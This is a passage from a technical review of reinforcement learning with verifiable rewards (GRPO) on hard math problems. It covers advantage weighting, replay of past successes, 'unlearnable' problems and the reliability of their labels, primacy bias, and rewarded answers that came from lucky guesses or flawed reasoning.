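The paper argues that GRPO gives too much weight to problems of medium difficulty. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, but the sum of their absolute values measures the group's total weight in the update. For $k$ successes in $G$ attempts, this sum is $2\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation and $2k(G-k)/G$ if it does not. In a group of eight, going from one success to four raises the sum from 5.3 to 8 with division and from 1.75 to 4 without it.

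Silent groups make the gap between problems larger. Without division, $n$ attempts at a problem with success rate $p$ have an average total weight of $2(n-1)p(1-p)$. To match a problem with a 50% success rate and eight attempts, a harder problem therefore needs

$$n = 1 + \frac{7}{4p(1-p)}$$

attempts. That is about 20 at a success rate of 10%, 178 at 1% and 1,750 at 0.1%. Increasing the group size for every problem does not help with this imbalance, because the weight of every problem grows by the same factor.

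The experiments fit this calculation. Larger groups without DARS only sped up convergence and could even lower pass@k, while DARS consistently raised it. Since the larger groups also used more attempts, extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain from DARS. But the paper reports only that the gain came "without extra inference cost at convergence", so the runs may not have made the same number of attempts overall.

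Plyusov and colleagues found the lowest pass@256 at an intermediate group size, so larger groups do not always reduce coverage. The effect probably depends on the range of group sizes and how long training continues.

*Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* also tested training on many more problems in each step. This raised pass@1 and kept entropy high, and combining it with DARS improved both pass@1 and pass@k. However, a larger batch uses more attempts per step, so part of the gain could come from using more attempts in total.

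Another option is to give each success more weight. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) amplifies the advantages on hard problems and reports gains on AIME for Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. However, amplification cannot help when every attempt in a group fails.

The DARS result gives some support to the transfer version of the claim, but it does not show how many successes the model needed to learn any particular training problem.

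### What a success does for its own problem

Yang's small physics run tracked individual training problems. The hard set contained problems that the model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, almost never solved. In 64 attempts per problem, it solved only 24% of the set at least once.

On 60 of 353 hard problems, the success rate rose from 10% to 28% when training returned to them, or to 31% with replay. The other 293 did not improve. Once the model had solved a problem, the gain appeared the next time training returned to it.

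This is some of the most direct evidence from a real language model that it can learn something about a problem from a few successes. But the model still failed the 60 problems most of the time, and they were not the hardest in the set. At a 10% success rate, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 57% of the time, so the result provides little evidence about problems the model solves once in a thousand attempts. Chen and colleagues also found many hard problems that stayed unlearned despite correct attempts.

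Successes on the 60 problems did not measurably help the model with the 293 other physics problems in the same training run, which is evidence against transfer. The model scored higher on new problems only because it finished more answers within the token limit. It used about half as many backtracking words, such as "wait" and "actually", but was right no more often on the problems it finished both before and after training. This agrees with Yang's comparison of twenty released models, in which reinforcement learning rarely helped a model solve problems that the starting model could not.

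A teacher's derivation raised the success rate on the problems it was written for from 12% to 59%, but similar problems did not improve. Because the derivation is outside help, this result does not test the model's own successes. It does suggest that a lack of transfer was not just due to small gains on the original problems.

A longer run might still produce transfer. In the puzzle world, the model needed about 35 successful groups to have an even chance of learning one shared habit. Physics problems require many different principles, so successes on 60 problems may have provided only a few examples of each principle.

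### Replaying earlier successes

GRPO normally discards an attempt after using it for an update. Replay keeps successful attempts and adds them to later groups. In a group of eight new failures and one stored success, the success has an advantage of +2.83 and each failure has an advantage of −0.35, so the group now provides a learning signal. Once the model has solved a problem, replay can include a success each time it trains on that problem, however rare new successes are.

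Replay repeats a single stored solution, so it reinforces that attempt's wording, detours and lucky guesses along with its useful reasoning. Several different successes would share the useful reasoning but not all of the incidental features. Replay is therefore most useful if it makes new successes more likely, since these can then replace the old one.

Replay needs no new attempts once the model has found a success, so the comparison in Yang's run is reasonably fair. The difference between 28% and 31% on 60 problems is small enough to be due to chance. In the factory-programming experiment described earlier, replay made the sudden rise happen earlier but slowed the climb that followed.

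*RLEP* (2025) tested replay on competition mathematics and reports better results on the American competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 after training on a single dataset. This suggests that replay can help with new problems, but a higher average score does not show that the model improved on the hard ones. A fair comparison would also count the attempts used to collect the stored successes. The paper does not establish which successes are most useful to replay. For a plateau on hard problems, the obvious candidates are successes on problems that the model now rarely solves.

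### Training only on the hardest problems

A simple way to make more attempts at hard problems is to remove the easy ones from the training set. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) compared training sets of equal size but different difficulty. Training on the hardest 10% of problems raised scores by up to 47%, while training on easy ones raised them by 3% to 15%. For example, Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 percentage points on GSM8K from the hard problems and 8.3 from the easy ones.

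Pikus and colleagues attribute this to the mix of successes and failures. The model soon solved the easy problems every time, so their groups no longer provided a training signal. The hard problems produced both successes and failures throughout training.

But these problems were hard only compared with the rest of the set. In one comparison, Pikus and colleagues counted a problem as one the model gets wrong if its success rate was below 25%. At a success rate of 20%, 83% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for avoiding problems the model has already mastered, but weak evidence about rare successes.

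The 39.4-point gain on GSM8K means that the model started at 60.6% or lower, which is a poor score for a recent 14-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. So some of the improvement may have come from learning to give answers in the expected format or to finish them in time.

Only the models trained on hard problems improved meaningfully on AIME 2025, by about 20% relative to their starting score. This is evidence for transfer, but AIME has 30 questions, so a 20% relative gain for a model that starts at 25% is only 1.5 more correct answers.

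This study set its budget as a number of problems because the researchers wanted to know which problems were worth paying people to annotate, which is a different question from how best to use a fixed number of attempts.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) later found much smaller gains on the hard problems themselves. The researchers took problems from MATH, removed those that remained unsolved after training, sorted the rest by success rate, and trained a separate Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model on each level of difficulty. The models improved on the easy levels but hardly at all on the hard ones, even with prolonged training. Successes on the hard problems may have been too rare, though a complete lack of them is unlikely because the researchers had already removed the unsolved problems.

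Hard problems were nevertheless the best ones for preserving coverage. The table shows pass@128 on three test sets after 512 training steps:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss that the other training sets caused. It is less clear whether it expanded what the model could do, because the gains over the starting model are small, with a difference of only one problem on MATH-500. The runs had the same number of steps, so runs on smaller sets repeated each problem more often, and the benefit may come partly from this repetition.

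When Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell because the model began to forget easier problems, but pass@128 rose steadily on test problems that the starting model had never solved. The starting model would have solved some of these problems if sampled again, but the same is true for the model trained on all problems, which improved much less. The larger gain from hard-only training is better evidence for transfer than the overall scores, which can hide both progress on hard problems and a lack of it.

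The researchers attribute the slow progress on hard problems to primacy bias, a tendency to keep relying on what the model learned first. Noukhovitch also links the Matthew effect to primacy bias, though with reservations. According to Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, reinforcement learning changes the model so little that a linear approximation around the starting model describes the result well:

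$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output for input $x$, $\theta_0$ is its parameters before reinforcement learning, and $\theta$ is its parameters afterward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual model and this approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four released models trained with reinforcement learning. It was 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained to imitate worked solutions.

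If the approximation holds for a whole run, the interference formula given earlier does too, at least roughly. How much a success on one problem helps with another would then depend mostly on the starting model. More successes could strengthen an existing connection between two problems but would rarely create a new one.

The measurements do not prove that this is why hard problems improve slowly. Imitation probably changed the models much more overall, and a linear approximation gets worse as the change grows. The hard-only run also moved away from the approximation as training continued, so the limit may not be permanent.

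Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues controlled what their models learned first by training small networks to recognize handwritten digits, using data in which some digits were much rarer than others. They then used GRPO with a reward for naming the right digit. The more uneven the original training data, the longer the networks took to learn the rare digits, but they eventually named every rare digit in the training set correctly. Training mainly on rare digits raised pass@k at first and then lowered it, as the networks forgot the common ones.

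## Problems that stay unsolved after correct answers are sampled

Rare successes can break a plateau only if the model can learn from them, and small models seem hardly able to do so on many problems. The main evidence is a study that Chen and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which is the most direct challenge so far to the claim that rare successes are enough. A later reanalysis confirmed that models improve unusually slowly on these problems, but it also found weaknesses in the method for identifying them and in the evidence for the proposed cause.

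### Rewarded problems that barely improve

Chen and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics problems using GRPO, with eight attempts per group and silent groups left out of the update. They called a problem hard if the starting model solved it in fewer than 10% of attempts. After training, they sampled 32 new attempts at each problem. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model had solved it at least once during training but still solved it in fewer than 10% of the new attempts.

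They ran each training setup three times to reduce noise. A problem counted as unlearnable or learnable only if all three runs agreed, and as never rewarded if any of the runs produced no success on it. The table gives the shares of all hard problems:

| Model | Training problems | Unlearnable | Learnable | Never rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH, levels 1–4 | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% |
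| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH, levels 3–5 | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DeepScaleR, about 40,000 problems | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% |

The remaining 9% to 22% earned rewards in every run but ended above the threshold in some runs and below it in others. Of the problems that were either learnable in all three runs or unlearnable in all three, about half were unlearnable.

A problem can improve a lot during training and still be labeled "unlearnable" because its success rate ends below 10%. Suppose training multiplies the odds of success by 7.4 on every problem, the factor used earlier to illustrate the Matthew effect. A success rate of 1% would then rise to 7%, and one of 5% would rise to 28%. The first problem would count as unlearnable and the second as learnable, although the odds rose by the same factor on both. Chen and colleagues did not match learnable and unlearnable problems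 by starting success rate, so different starting rates may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

### Supplying more successes

Unlearnable problems may stay unsolved because they produce too few successes. To test this, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 attempts at each problem instead of eight and kept one success and seven failures for the update. If all 32 attempts failed, they inserted a stored success from earlier in training, using each one at most twice. Every group in the update therefore contained exactly one success, whether or not the problem was learnable.

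The learnable problems improved more slowly than before, because many of their groups would otherwise have contained several successes. But they did improve, and the unlearnable problems still did not. This is good evidence that the number of successes per group does not explain the gap between them. The number of groups with a success could still contribute, because the method skipped any problem that had neither a new success nor a usable stored one. In the puzzle world, the number of successful groups predicted learning.

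In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on only the unlearnable problems, making many passes through the set and sampling answers in groups of 64. At a success rate of 3%, about 86% of groups that size contain a correct answer, compared with 22% of groups of eight. The average reward still did not meaningfully improve. In Yang's physics run, which used a larger model, performance on some hard problems did improve when training returned to them.

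The researchers also trained the 0.5B model to imitate 800 correct solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model: 200 for unlearnable problems, 200 for learnable ones and 400 for easy ones. The success rate rose on the easy and learnable problems but hardly at all on the unlearnable ones. Since imitation gives the model a whole solution to copy, a shortage of successes cannot explain this result. However, the researchers selected the solutions by their final answers, so some may have contained faulty reasoning, most likely on the hardest problems.

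### Loosening the brakes on the update

The update rule might also keep the model from learning from the correct answers it samples. Clipping and the drift penalty could both weaken learning more for correct answers to which the starting model assigns a low probability.

Chen and colleagues found no sign of this. Correct solutions to unlearnable problems were about as probable under the starting model as correct solutions to other problems, and clipping affected all groups of problems about equally. Neither allowing larger increases in probability nor removing the drift penalty made a difference to the unlearnable problems.

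They then looked for interference within a group. Each attempt has a gradient, the direction its update would move the parameters. If successes and failures on the same problem share most of their steps, reinforcing the successes and discouraging the failures could largely cancel out. At the start of training, successes and failures on hard problems had very similar gradients. During training, these gradients became opposed on learnable problems, as they already were on easy ones, but stayed similar on unlearnable ones.

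Chen and colleagues treat opposed gradients as evidence of interference and conclude that unlearnable problems do not suffer from it. That conclusion holds if the gradients include the sign of the advantage, but it reverses if they show only the direction that makes each attempt more probable. The GRPO update depends on the difference between the average directions of the successes and the failures, so similar directions would leave little to learn from. On that reading, the model learns to tell right attempts from wrong ones on learnable problems but never does on unlearnable ones.

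### Gradients unlike those of other problems

Chen and colleagues propose that the model represents unlearnable problems badly, so nothing it learns from other problems applies to them. To test this, they took 100 problems from each group, sampled 1,000 attempts per problem from the starting model, and averaged the gradients of the successful attempts for each problem. They then compared these averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposed ones.

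For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gradients of easy problems were closely aligned, with similarities above 0.7. The gradients of unlearnable problems had little similarity to those of easy or learnable problems, or to each other. They were still unusual after 50 training steps.

Training on a success on one problem does little for another if their gradients are nearly unrelated, according to the interference formula given earlier. Low similarity could therefore explain why unlearnable problems benefit so little from training on other problems, but not why they fail to benefit from their own successes. Different successes on the same problem may also have unrelated gradients, for instance because each reached the correct answer by chance in a different way. Averaging all the successes on a problem into one gradient hides whether this is the case.

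Even nearly identical problems could have quite different gradients. One unlearnable problem asks for the positive integer $x$ with

$$x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3) + 1 = 379^2$$

GPT-5 wrote five variants of the original problem, such as the same equation with 991 in place of 379. The left side always equals $(x^2+3x+1)^2$, so one method solves both versions, giving 18 for the original and 30 for the variant. Yet the gradient similarity between the original problem and its variants was only 0.30.

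For every unlearnable problem, the researchers had GPT-5 write five similar problems and break the original into subproblems leading to its solution. They checked the answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro and trained the model on these variants. The model learned the subproblems even faster than the original learnable problems, but it improved only slightly on the unlearnable ones, and only after about 60 steps. By then, pass@16 on held-out problems had been falling for some time, so the late gain was probably memorization.

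Training on easier problems first did not help either. The researchers trained the model without the unlearnable problems until it stopped improving and then added them. The success rate on these problems rose no faster than in ordinary training, and accuracy on held-out problems dropped after the switch. This differs from the graph-search and multiplication experiments described earlier, where the right easier problems made hard ones learnable. In those experiments, researchers knew which skill the hard problems required, and the easier problems exercised it.

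The most promising remedy was mid-training, which is further training on selected text between a model's initial training and its reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.2-3B with two OctoThinker models, which other researchers had made from Llama by mid-training on 20 billion tokens. In both OctoThinker models, the gradients from hard MATH problems were more similar to those from the rest of the training problems than they were in the original Llama.

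This supports the idea that mid-training can change how a model represents hard problems. But Chen and colleagues did not run RLVR on the OctoThinker models to test whether unlearnable problems had become learnable. Mid-training also tends to raise success rates, and averaging over more successes per problem can by itself raise the measured similarity.

### Slow improvement and few updates

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with five training runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 MATH problems, using the labels that Chen and colleagues had published. Per 100 training steps, the success rate rose by 38.0 percentage points on easy problems, 11.2 on learnable ones and 4.2 on unlearnable ones. The 95% confidence interval for the unlearnable problems is 2.6 to 5.9, so their success rate did improve, at a little over a third of the rate for learnable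 problems.

In the replication's 12 passes through the training set, an unlearnable problem produced a mixed group, and so a learning signal, only 2.1 times on average, compared with 3.1 times for a learnable problem and 5.3 for an easy one. Three updates on its own attempts seem unlikely to account for the whole rise in a learnable problem's success rate. Much of the gain probably came from updates on other problems. If so, the problems labeled unlearnable may be those that receive little transfer.

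Chakma and colleagues considered whether fewer updates explain the slower improvement. Of the 156 unlearnable problems they examined, 35 had at least as many updates as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. Each of the 156 received an update in at least one of the five runs. A lack of updates therefore explains at most part of the slower improvement, although the problems received too few updates to tell how they would respond to 50 or 100 successful groups.

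They also found that dividing by the standard deviation does not weaken updates on hard problems. When a group contained both correct and incorrect answers, the division made the update about 17% larger for unlearnable problems than for easy ones, as the advantage formula predicts for groups with a single success.

The replication used far less computing power than the original. Chakma and colleagues trained on a single consumer graphics card with answers of at most 1,024 tokens, while the original training scripts allowed 5,120 tokens and 50 passes through a larger training set. A short limit cuts off more answers on hard problems, so the rates of improvement might differ under the original settings. The reanalysis also does not test the finding of slow improvement in a larger model.

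### Unreliable labels for hard problems

Which problems count as unlearnable depends heavily on how researchers combine their runs. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 problems that one trained model solved in no more than 10% of 128 attempts, and changed only the rule for removing never-rewarded problems:

| Rule | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Remove a problem if any of the five runs never rewarded it | 74 |
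| Apply the rule to each run separately | 145–150 |
| Remove a problem only if the model failed all 128 test attempts | 181 |
| Remove a problem only if none of the five runs rewarded it | 228 |

Chen and colleagues used the rule in the first row, but combined three runs instead of five. Adding runs does not make the result more accurate, because the rule selects only problems that both look hard and yield a reward in every run. With enough runs, only problems with a success rate of zero look hard every time, and those problems never yield a reward. The selected set therefore shrinks toward nothing as the number of runs grows.

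The same issue affects the never-rewarded problems. The first rule removed 218 problems, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in the 128 test attempts. The original study's high shares of never-rewarded problems therefore include many that the models could sometimes solve.

Much of the instability comes from testing each problem too few times. With 32 attempts and a 10% threshold, a problem counts as hard if at most three attempts succeed. A problem with a true success rate of 5% is labeled hard 93% of the time, compared with 60% for a true rate of 10% and 27% for 15%. Many problems are close enough to the threshold that their label depends on chance.

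Chakma and colleagues compared two sets of problems by their Jaccard similarity, the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two tests of the same model with 32 attempts per problem gave a similarity of 0.80, while tests of separately trained models gave 0.75. So about four-fifths of the apparent disagreement between training runs arises even without any difference in training.

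They then worked out how many attempts reliable labels would require. Let $q_N(p)$ be the chance that a problem with success rate $p$ counts as hard after $N$ attempts, and let $F$ describe how success rates vary across the problems. The expected similarity between two tests is

$$J_N = \frac{\int q_N(p)^2\,dF(p)}{\int \big(2q_N(p) - q_N(p)^2\big)\,dF(p)}$$

The numerator is the share of problems that both tests label hard, and the denominator is the share that at least one test labels hard. For this model and training set, the formula gives a similarity of 0.63 with eight attempts and 0.73 with 16. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 takes about 40 attempts, 0.90 takes 242 and 0.95 takes 2,111. Chakma and colleagues fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before running those tests. The measured values were about 0.03 higher than predicted, within the stated margins.

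One large test works better than several small ones that use the same total number of attempts. Labeling the problems from all 128 attempts together gave a similarity of 0.88, while splitting the same number into four tests of 32 and requiring all four to agree gave 0.79.

The short token limit does not explain the unstable labels. When Chakma and colleagues repeated the test with a limit of 5,120 tokens, the share of cut-off answers fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of hard problems changed no more than it did between two identical tests.

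These results cast doubt on claims about particular problems more than on the overall pattern. The published groups improved at clearly different rates even though their labels were unreliable. Random mislabeling tends to make two groups look more alike, so the true difference could be larger than the measured one. Training recipes that sort problems by difficulty may tolerate some errors. In one experiment, removing 5.0% or 27.6% of the usable training signal, under two definitions of difficulty, changed final accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the experiment was too small to detect differences of that size reliably.

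### A smaller gap between gradients

The gradient evidence has its own measurement weakness, because each problem's gradient is an average over its successes and hard problems have few. The unlearnable problems that Chakma and colleagues examined had a median of eight successes in 200 attempts, while easy ones had 65.

An average over few successes is noisier, and noise makes two gradients look less alike than they are. Suppose each problem has a true gradient and every success adds random noise, with $\rho$ the squared length of the noise relative to that of the true gradient. Averaging over $K$ successes per problem then multiplies the measured similarity by about

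$$\frac{1}{1 + \rho/K}$$

If $\rho$ is 10, the factor is 0.44 for eight successes and 0.87 for 65, so easy problems would appear about twice as similar to each other as unlearnable ones even if the true similarities were equal.

Chakma and colleagues found that easy problems were 2.33 times as similar to one another as unlearnable problems. When they used the same number of successes (11) for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.88), which is about half the original gap on a logarithmic scale.

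The corrected figure is also biased, because it includes only the 28 of 71 unlearnable problems that had 11 successes. These were among the easier ones, so the gap for the whole group might be larger. The remaining gap is still evidence that the gradients of unlearnable problems differ, but much weaker evidence that faulty representations cause the slow learning. A problem with a lower success rate and less consistent solutions might have an unusual gradient for some other reason.

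### Primacy bias

A broader explanation is primacy bias, a model's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. If RLVR barely changes a model's internal features, a problem that the starting model represents poorly will stay poorly represented, no matter how many correct answers are rewarded.

In their digit-recognition experiment, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues made the share of the $i$-th most common digit in the initial training data proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. With $\beta = 1.2$, the most common digit makes up about 41% of the data and the rarest about 3%. When they applied GRPO to a network trained on such data, pass@k eventually fell, whether the new training data favored common digits, favored rare digits or represented all digits equally. It did not fall in networks that started GRPO with random parameters. More uneven initial data also led to updates that changed fewer parameters.

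The comparison shows that the initial training matters, but there are two possible reasons. The network may have become rigid, as the researchers suggest. Or it may have become so confident in the common digits that it rarely guessed the rare ones, in which case the problem would be an ordinary shortage of successes. A network with random parameters has no strong preference among the ten digits, so it can earn rewards on all of them from the start.

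For language models, the researchers compared the main directions of variation in each layer's activity before and after training. Reinforcement learning rotated these directions only slightly, while imitating worked solutions rotated them much more. The researchers also calculated the dot products between gradients for pairs drawn from 256 examples, the same kind of quantity that appears in the interference formula. These barely changed during reinforcement learning but changed much more during imitation. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for arithmetic, finding that RLVR changes the model's final output probabilities but leaves its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

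If these dot products stay nearly constant, a problem that starts with an unusual gradient should keep it. This fits the low similarity Chen and colleagues found after 50 steps, but they also found that the gradients of easy problems had changed drastically by then. The two studies measure different gradients, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the change in easy problems' gradients suggests that the relationships between problems are not completely fixed.

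The share of parameters that training left unchanged is less consistent evidence. It was between 46% and 80% in the models trained with reinforcement learning. In the two models trained by imitation, it was 3% and 70%, and the higher figure was not far below the share in a reinforcement-learning model built from the same starting model.

The earlier finding that hard problems improved little, even when a model trained only on them, also needs some qualification. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues ranked the problems by their success rate after a first round of reinforcement learning, so the hardest level consisted of problems on which one training run had already ended with poor results. This selection makes slow progress in a second run more likely. Each experiment was also run only once.

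Training on hard problems alone preserved coverage best in the Qwen model discussed earlier, and in a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it again did better than training on everything. But it did not widen overall coverage in Llama, as pass@128 shows:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.0% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| All | 50.4% | 51.0% | 83.4% |
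| Hard only | 57.8% | 51.6% | 89.1% |

On problems the starting model had never solved, training only on hard problems gave higher pass@128 than training on all problems. As in the longer Qwen run, the model could still learn from hard problems, but it may have gained less on them than it forgot on easier ones.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Chen and colleagues suspected that many successes on unlearnable problems did not come from sound reasoning. One problem asks for the volume of the region where

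$$|x+y+z| + |x+y-z| \le 8$$

and $x$, $y$ and $z$ are all at least zero. The left side is twice the larger of $x+y$ and $z$, so both must be at most 4. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, which gives a volume of 32. The model instead described a square with corners at negative coordinates, which the problem rules out, calculated its area as 256, and multiplied by an unexplained 1/8. This also gave 32, so it earned the full reward.

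In another problem, a boy repays a debt by babysitting for 39 hours, with hourly pay that rises from $1 to $6 and then starts again at $1. The model added up some of the hours incorrectly, got 44, then multiplied by 3 without justification and reached the correct answer of $132.

To find out how common this was, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rate the reasoning in correct attempts from 0 to 5. The ratings were lowest for unlearnable problems, and the gap to learnable problems widened during training. But a low rating can mean careless writing as well as a lucky answer, so the ratings can't be used to work out what share of successes came from luck.

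Other studies suggest that this share can be large on hard problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used generated grade-school problems, for which a program can check every step. The reasoning was invalid in 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20 and 31.6% on those with 23. Training for twice as long did not change this.

Even without a clever mistake, a model can sometimes guess the answer. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, examined the answers in MATH, the collection behind two of the three original experiments on unlearnable problems. About 24% are whole numbers from −10 to 10, and a random guess in that range is right 4.8% of the time. If the model reasons soundly with probability $s$ and otherwise guesses correctly with probability $g$, its success rate is

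$$p = s + (1-s)\,g$$

With $s = 1\%$ and $g = 4.8\%$, the success rate is 5.7%, and more than four in five successes are guesses. Such a problem would count as hard, and the model would earn rewards on it but learn nothing useful from most of them.

Wang and colleagues point out that GRPO gives a lone correct answer the same large weight whether it came from a lucky guess or sound reasoning. When they gave every success the same weight, however rare, Qwen2.5-0.5B's average score rose from 38.5% to 43.1% on four tests with few possible answers, such as multiple choice. It hardly changed on four tests with open answers. This fits the idea that lucky guesses do harm, but the method also gives less weight to rare sound solutions, and the experiment did not track hard problems separately.

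The opposite view is that luck averages out. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding answers favors sound reasoning as long as sound reasoning is more likely to lead to the right answer. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning and $\beta$ the chance after unsound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

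$$\frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \quad\text{for sound attempts and}\quad -\frac{s\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \quad\text{for unsound ones}$$

where $p$ is now $s\alpha + (1-s)\beta$. In the guessing example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 4.8\%$, sound attempts have an average advantage of about +4.1 and unsound ones about −0.04. Enough updates would therefore favor sound reasoning, even though most successes are guesses.

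A hard problem may not get enough updates for this. In the same example, only about one in five successful groups of eight includes a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. If the problem contributes two such groups in a run, close to the average that Chakma and colleagues measured, there is a 63% chance that neither includes one.

The argument also fails if unsound reasoning reaches the correct answer as reliably as sound reasoning, for instance when the model remembers the answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained on answer rewards. Human reviewers found solutions that wandered and then jumped to the correct result without justification. The researchers call these jumps miracle steps. When the model had to name the answer without reasoning, the correct one was among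 its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. This suggests that the model had memorized answers, but does not prove that it used them.

Rewarding a correct guess should leave the success rate low, because the model is unlikely to repeat the guess. If the model has memorized the answer, rewarding it should raise the success rate on that problem without improving the model on others. Chen and colleagues noticed something like this in longer runs, where the success rate on some unlearnable problems suddenly rose while accuracy on held-out problems fell.

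Mang and colleagues trained another model with a reward that graded its reasoning against a list of criteria for each problem, to test the effect of rewarding sounder successes. Its pass@1024 on AIME 2024, counting only answers with sound reasoning, was 62.6%, compared with 26.7% for the model trained on answers alone. Ordinary pass@1024 was also higher, at about 84% compared with 58%. This is strong evidence that the choice of reward limited what the first model learned. But the gain cannot be attributed solely to removing lucky answers, because the criteria also gave the second model information about how to solve each problem, and graded rewards can provide a signal even when every final answer is wrong.

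Two smaller findings are consistent with hard problems being poor training material. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on one problem at a time and examined their internal features, which are patterns of activity linked to particular kinds of text. Training on problems of medium difficulty strengthened features linked to mathematical operations, while training on hard ones weakened those features and strengthened others linked to wordy filler. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) concludes that very hard problems add noise to GRPO training in small models.

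There is good evidence that small models improve slowly on some problems even when they are rewarded for correct answers, but the cause is still unknown. Poor representations, little transfer from other problems and lucky answers could all contribute. No study has measured how much luck contributes, and Chakma and colleagues could not do so because they had not stored the answers their models wrote during training. A future study could store those answers, have a reliable checker grade the reasoning, and test whether the number of correct answers with sound reasoning predicts improvement on a problem better than the total number of correct answers does. If models still improved slowly on problems with many soundly reasoned correct answers, luck could not be the main cause.

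## Problems the model never solves unaided

If every attempt at a problem fails, plain GRPO can improve the model's success rate on that problem only by training on other problems. Some researchers have tried to get around this by changing how the model explores or what it learns from failures. Others give the model help, such as the opening of a solution, an easier version of the question or a teacher's steps.

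In these studies, "never" means "not in a certain number of attempts". At the usual 95% confidence level, 16 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%, 64 with up to 4.6%, and 128 with up to 2.3%. Some of the problems are therefore rarely solved rather than impossible, so a fair test has to include a measurement of how far ordinary training gets on them without help.

### More exploration without outside help

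*POPE* uses the strictest threshold, selecting mathematics problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts of up to 32K tokens each. The researchers trained the model on 256 such problems in groups of eight and tried several changes meant to make it explore more.

One method was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping many next tokens plausible. Entropy rose out of control early in training and stayed high, and the model solved about as many problems as it did with plain GRPO.

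Loosening the clipping rule let a rare success raise the probability of its tokens further in one step. This also increased entropy, but it didn't make more problems solvable. The researchers suggest that one update can't teach the model a whole unlikely solution, and mainly raises the probability of a few unlikely tokens in it, often words like "Wait" that many different continuations can follow. Later attempts then become more random instead of more like the success.

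They also rewarded pass@k directly, using a formula that gives failures some credit if another attempt in the group succeeds. In a group of eight with one success and $k = 4$, the success earns 0.5 and each failure 0.21. With $k = 8$, all eight attempts earn the same reward, so the group gives no learning signal. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero for any $k$. In the experiments, larger $k$ lowered both pass@1 and the number of problems solved.

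Plain GRPO, however, did better on these problems than their selection would suggest. Pass@1 rose from 0.57% to 13.55%, and pass@16 from 7.42% to 32.89%. The starting model had failed every attempt in the selection test, so its 0.57% must come from new attempts. A model with a 0.57% chance of solving a problem would fail 128 times in a row about 48% of the time. At the same rate, one pass through 256 problems, with eight attempts at each, would produce about 12 successes, so plain GRPO had successes to reinforce from the start.

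This is good evidence that rare successes can restart learning. In a smaller experiment in *POPE* on a single hard problem, the model often earned no reward until one attempt succeeded by chance, and then its success rate climbed quickly.

Adding an unrelated easy problem made learning the hard one much slower. *POPE* is inconsistent about the effect of adding a closely related easy problem. According to the text, it sped up learning slightly, but according to a figure caption, learning was slower than with the hard problem alone.

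Adding easy problems also did harm in the larger experiment. When the researchers added 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time, pass@1 on the hard set reached only 8.22%. With about 1,000 easy problems, it reached 2.24%. They attribute this to interference between problems. But only about one in five problems in the second mixture was hard, so unless training lasted longer, the model also made far fewer attempts at the hard ones. In the graph-search task described earlier, by contrast, easier problems that exercised the missing skill made hard ones learnable.

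An earlier draft of *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* tracked an ordinary training run on mixed problems. The share of problems that the model failed 16 times in a row fell at first and later rose again, while the share it solved every time kept growing. After about 150 steps, the model failed some problems that the starting model had solved.

### A signal from silent groups

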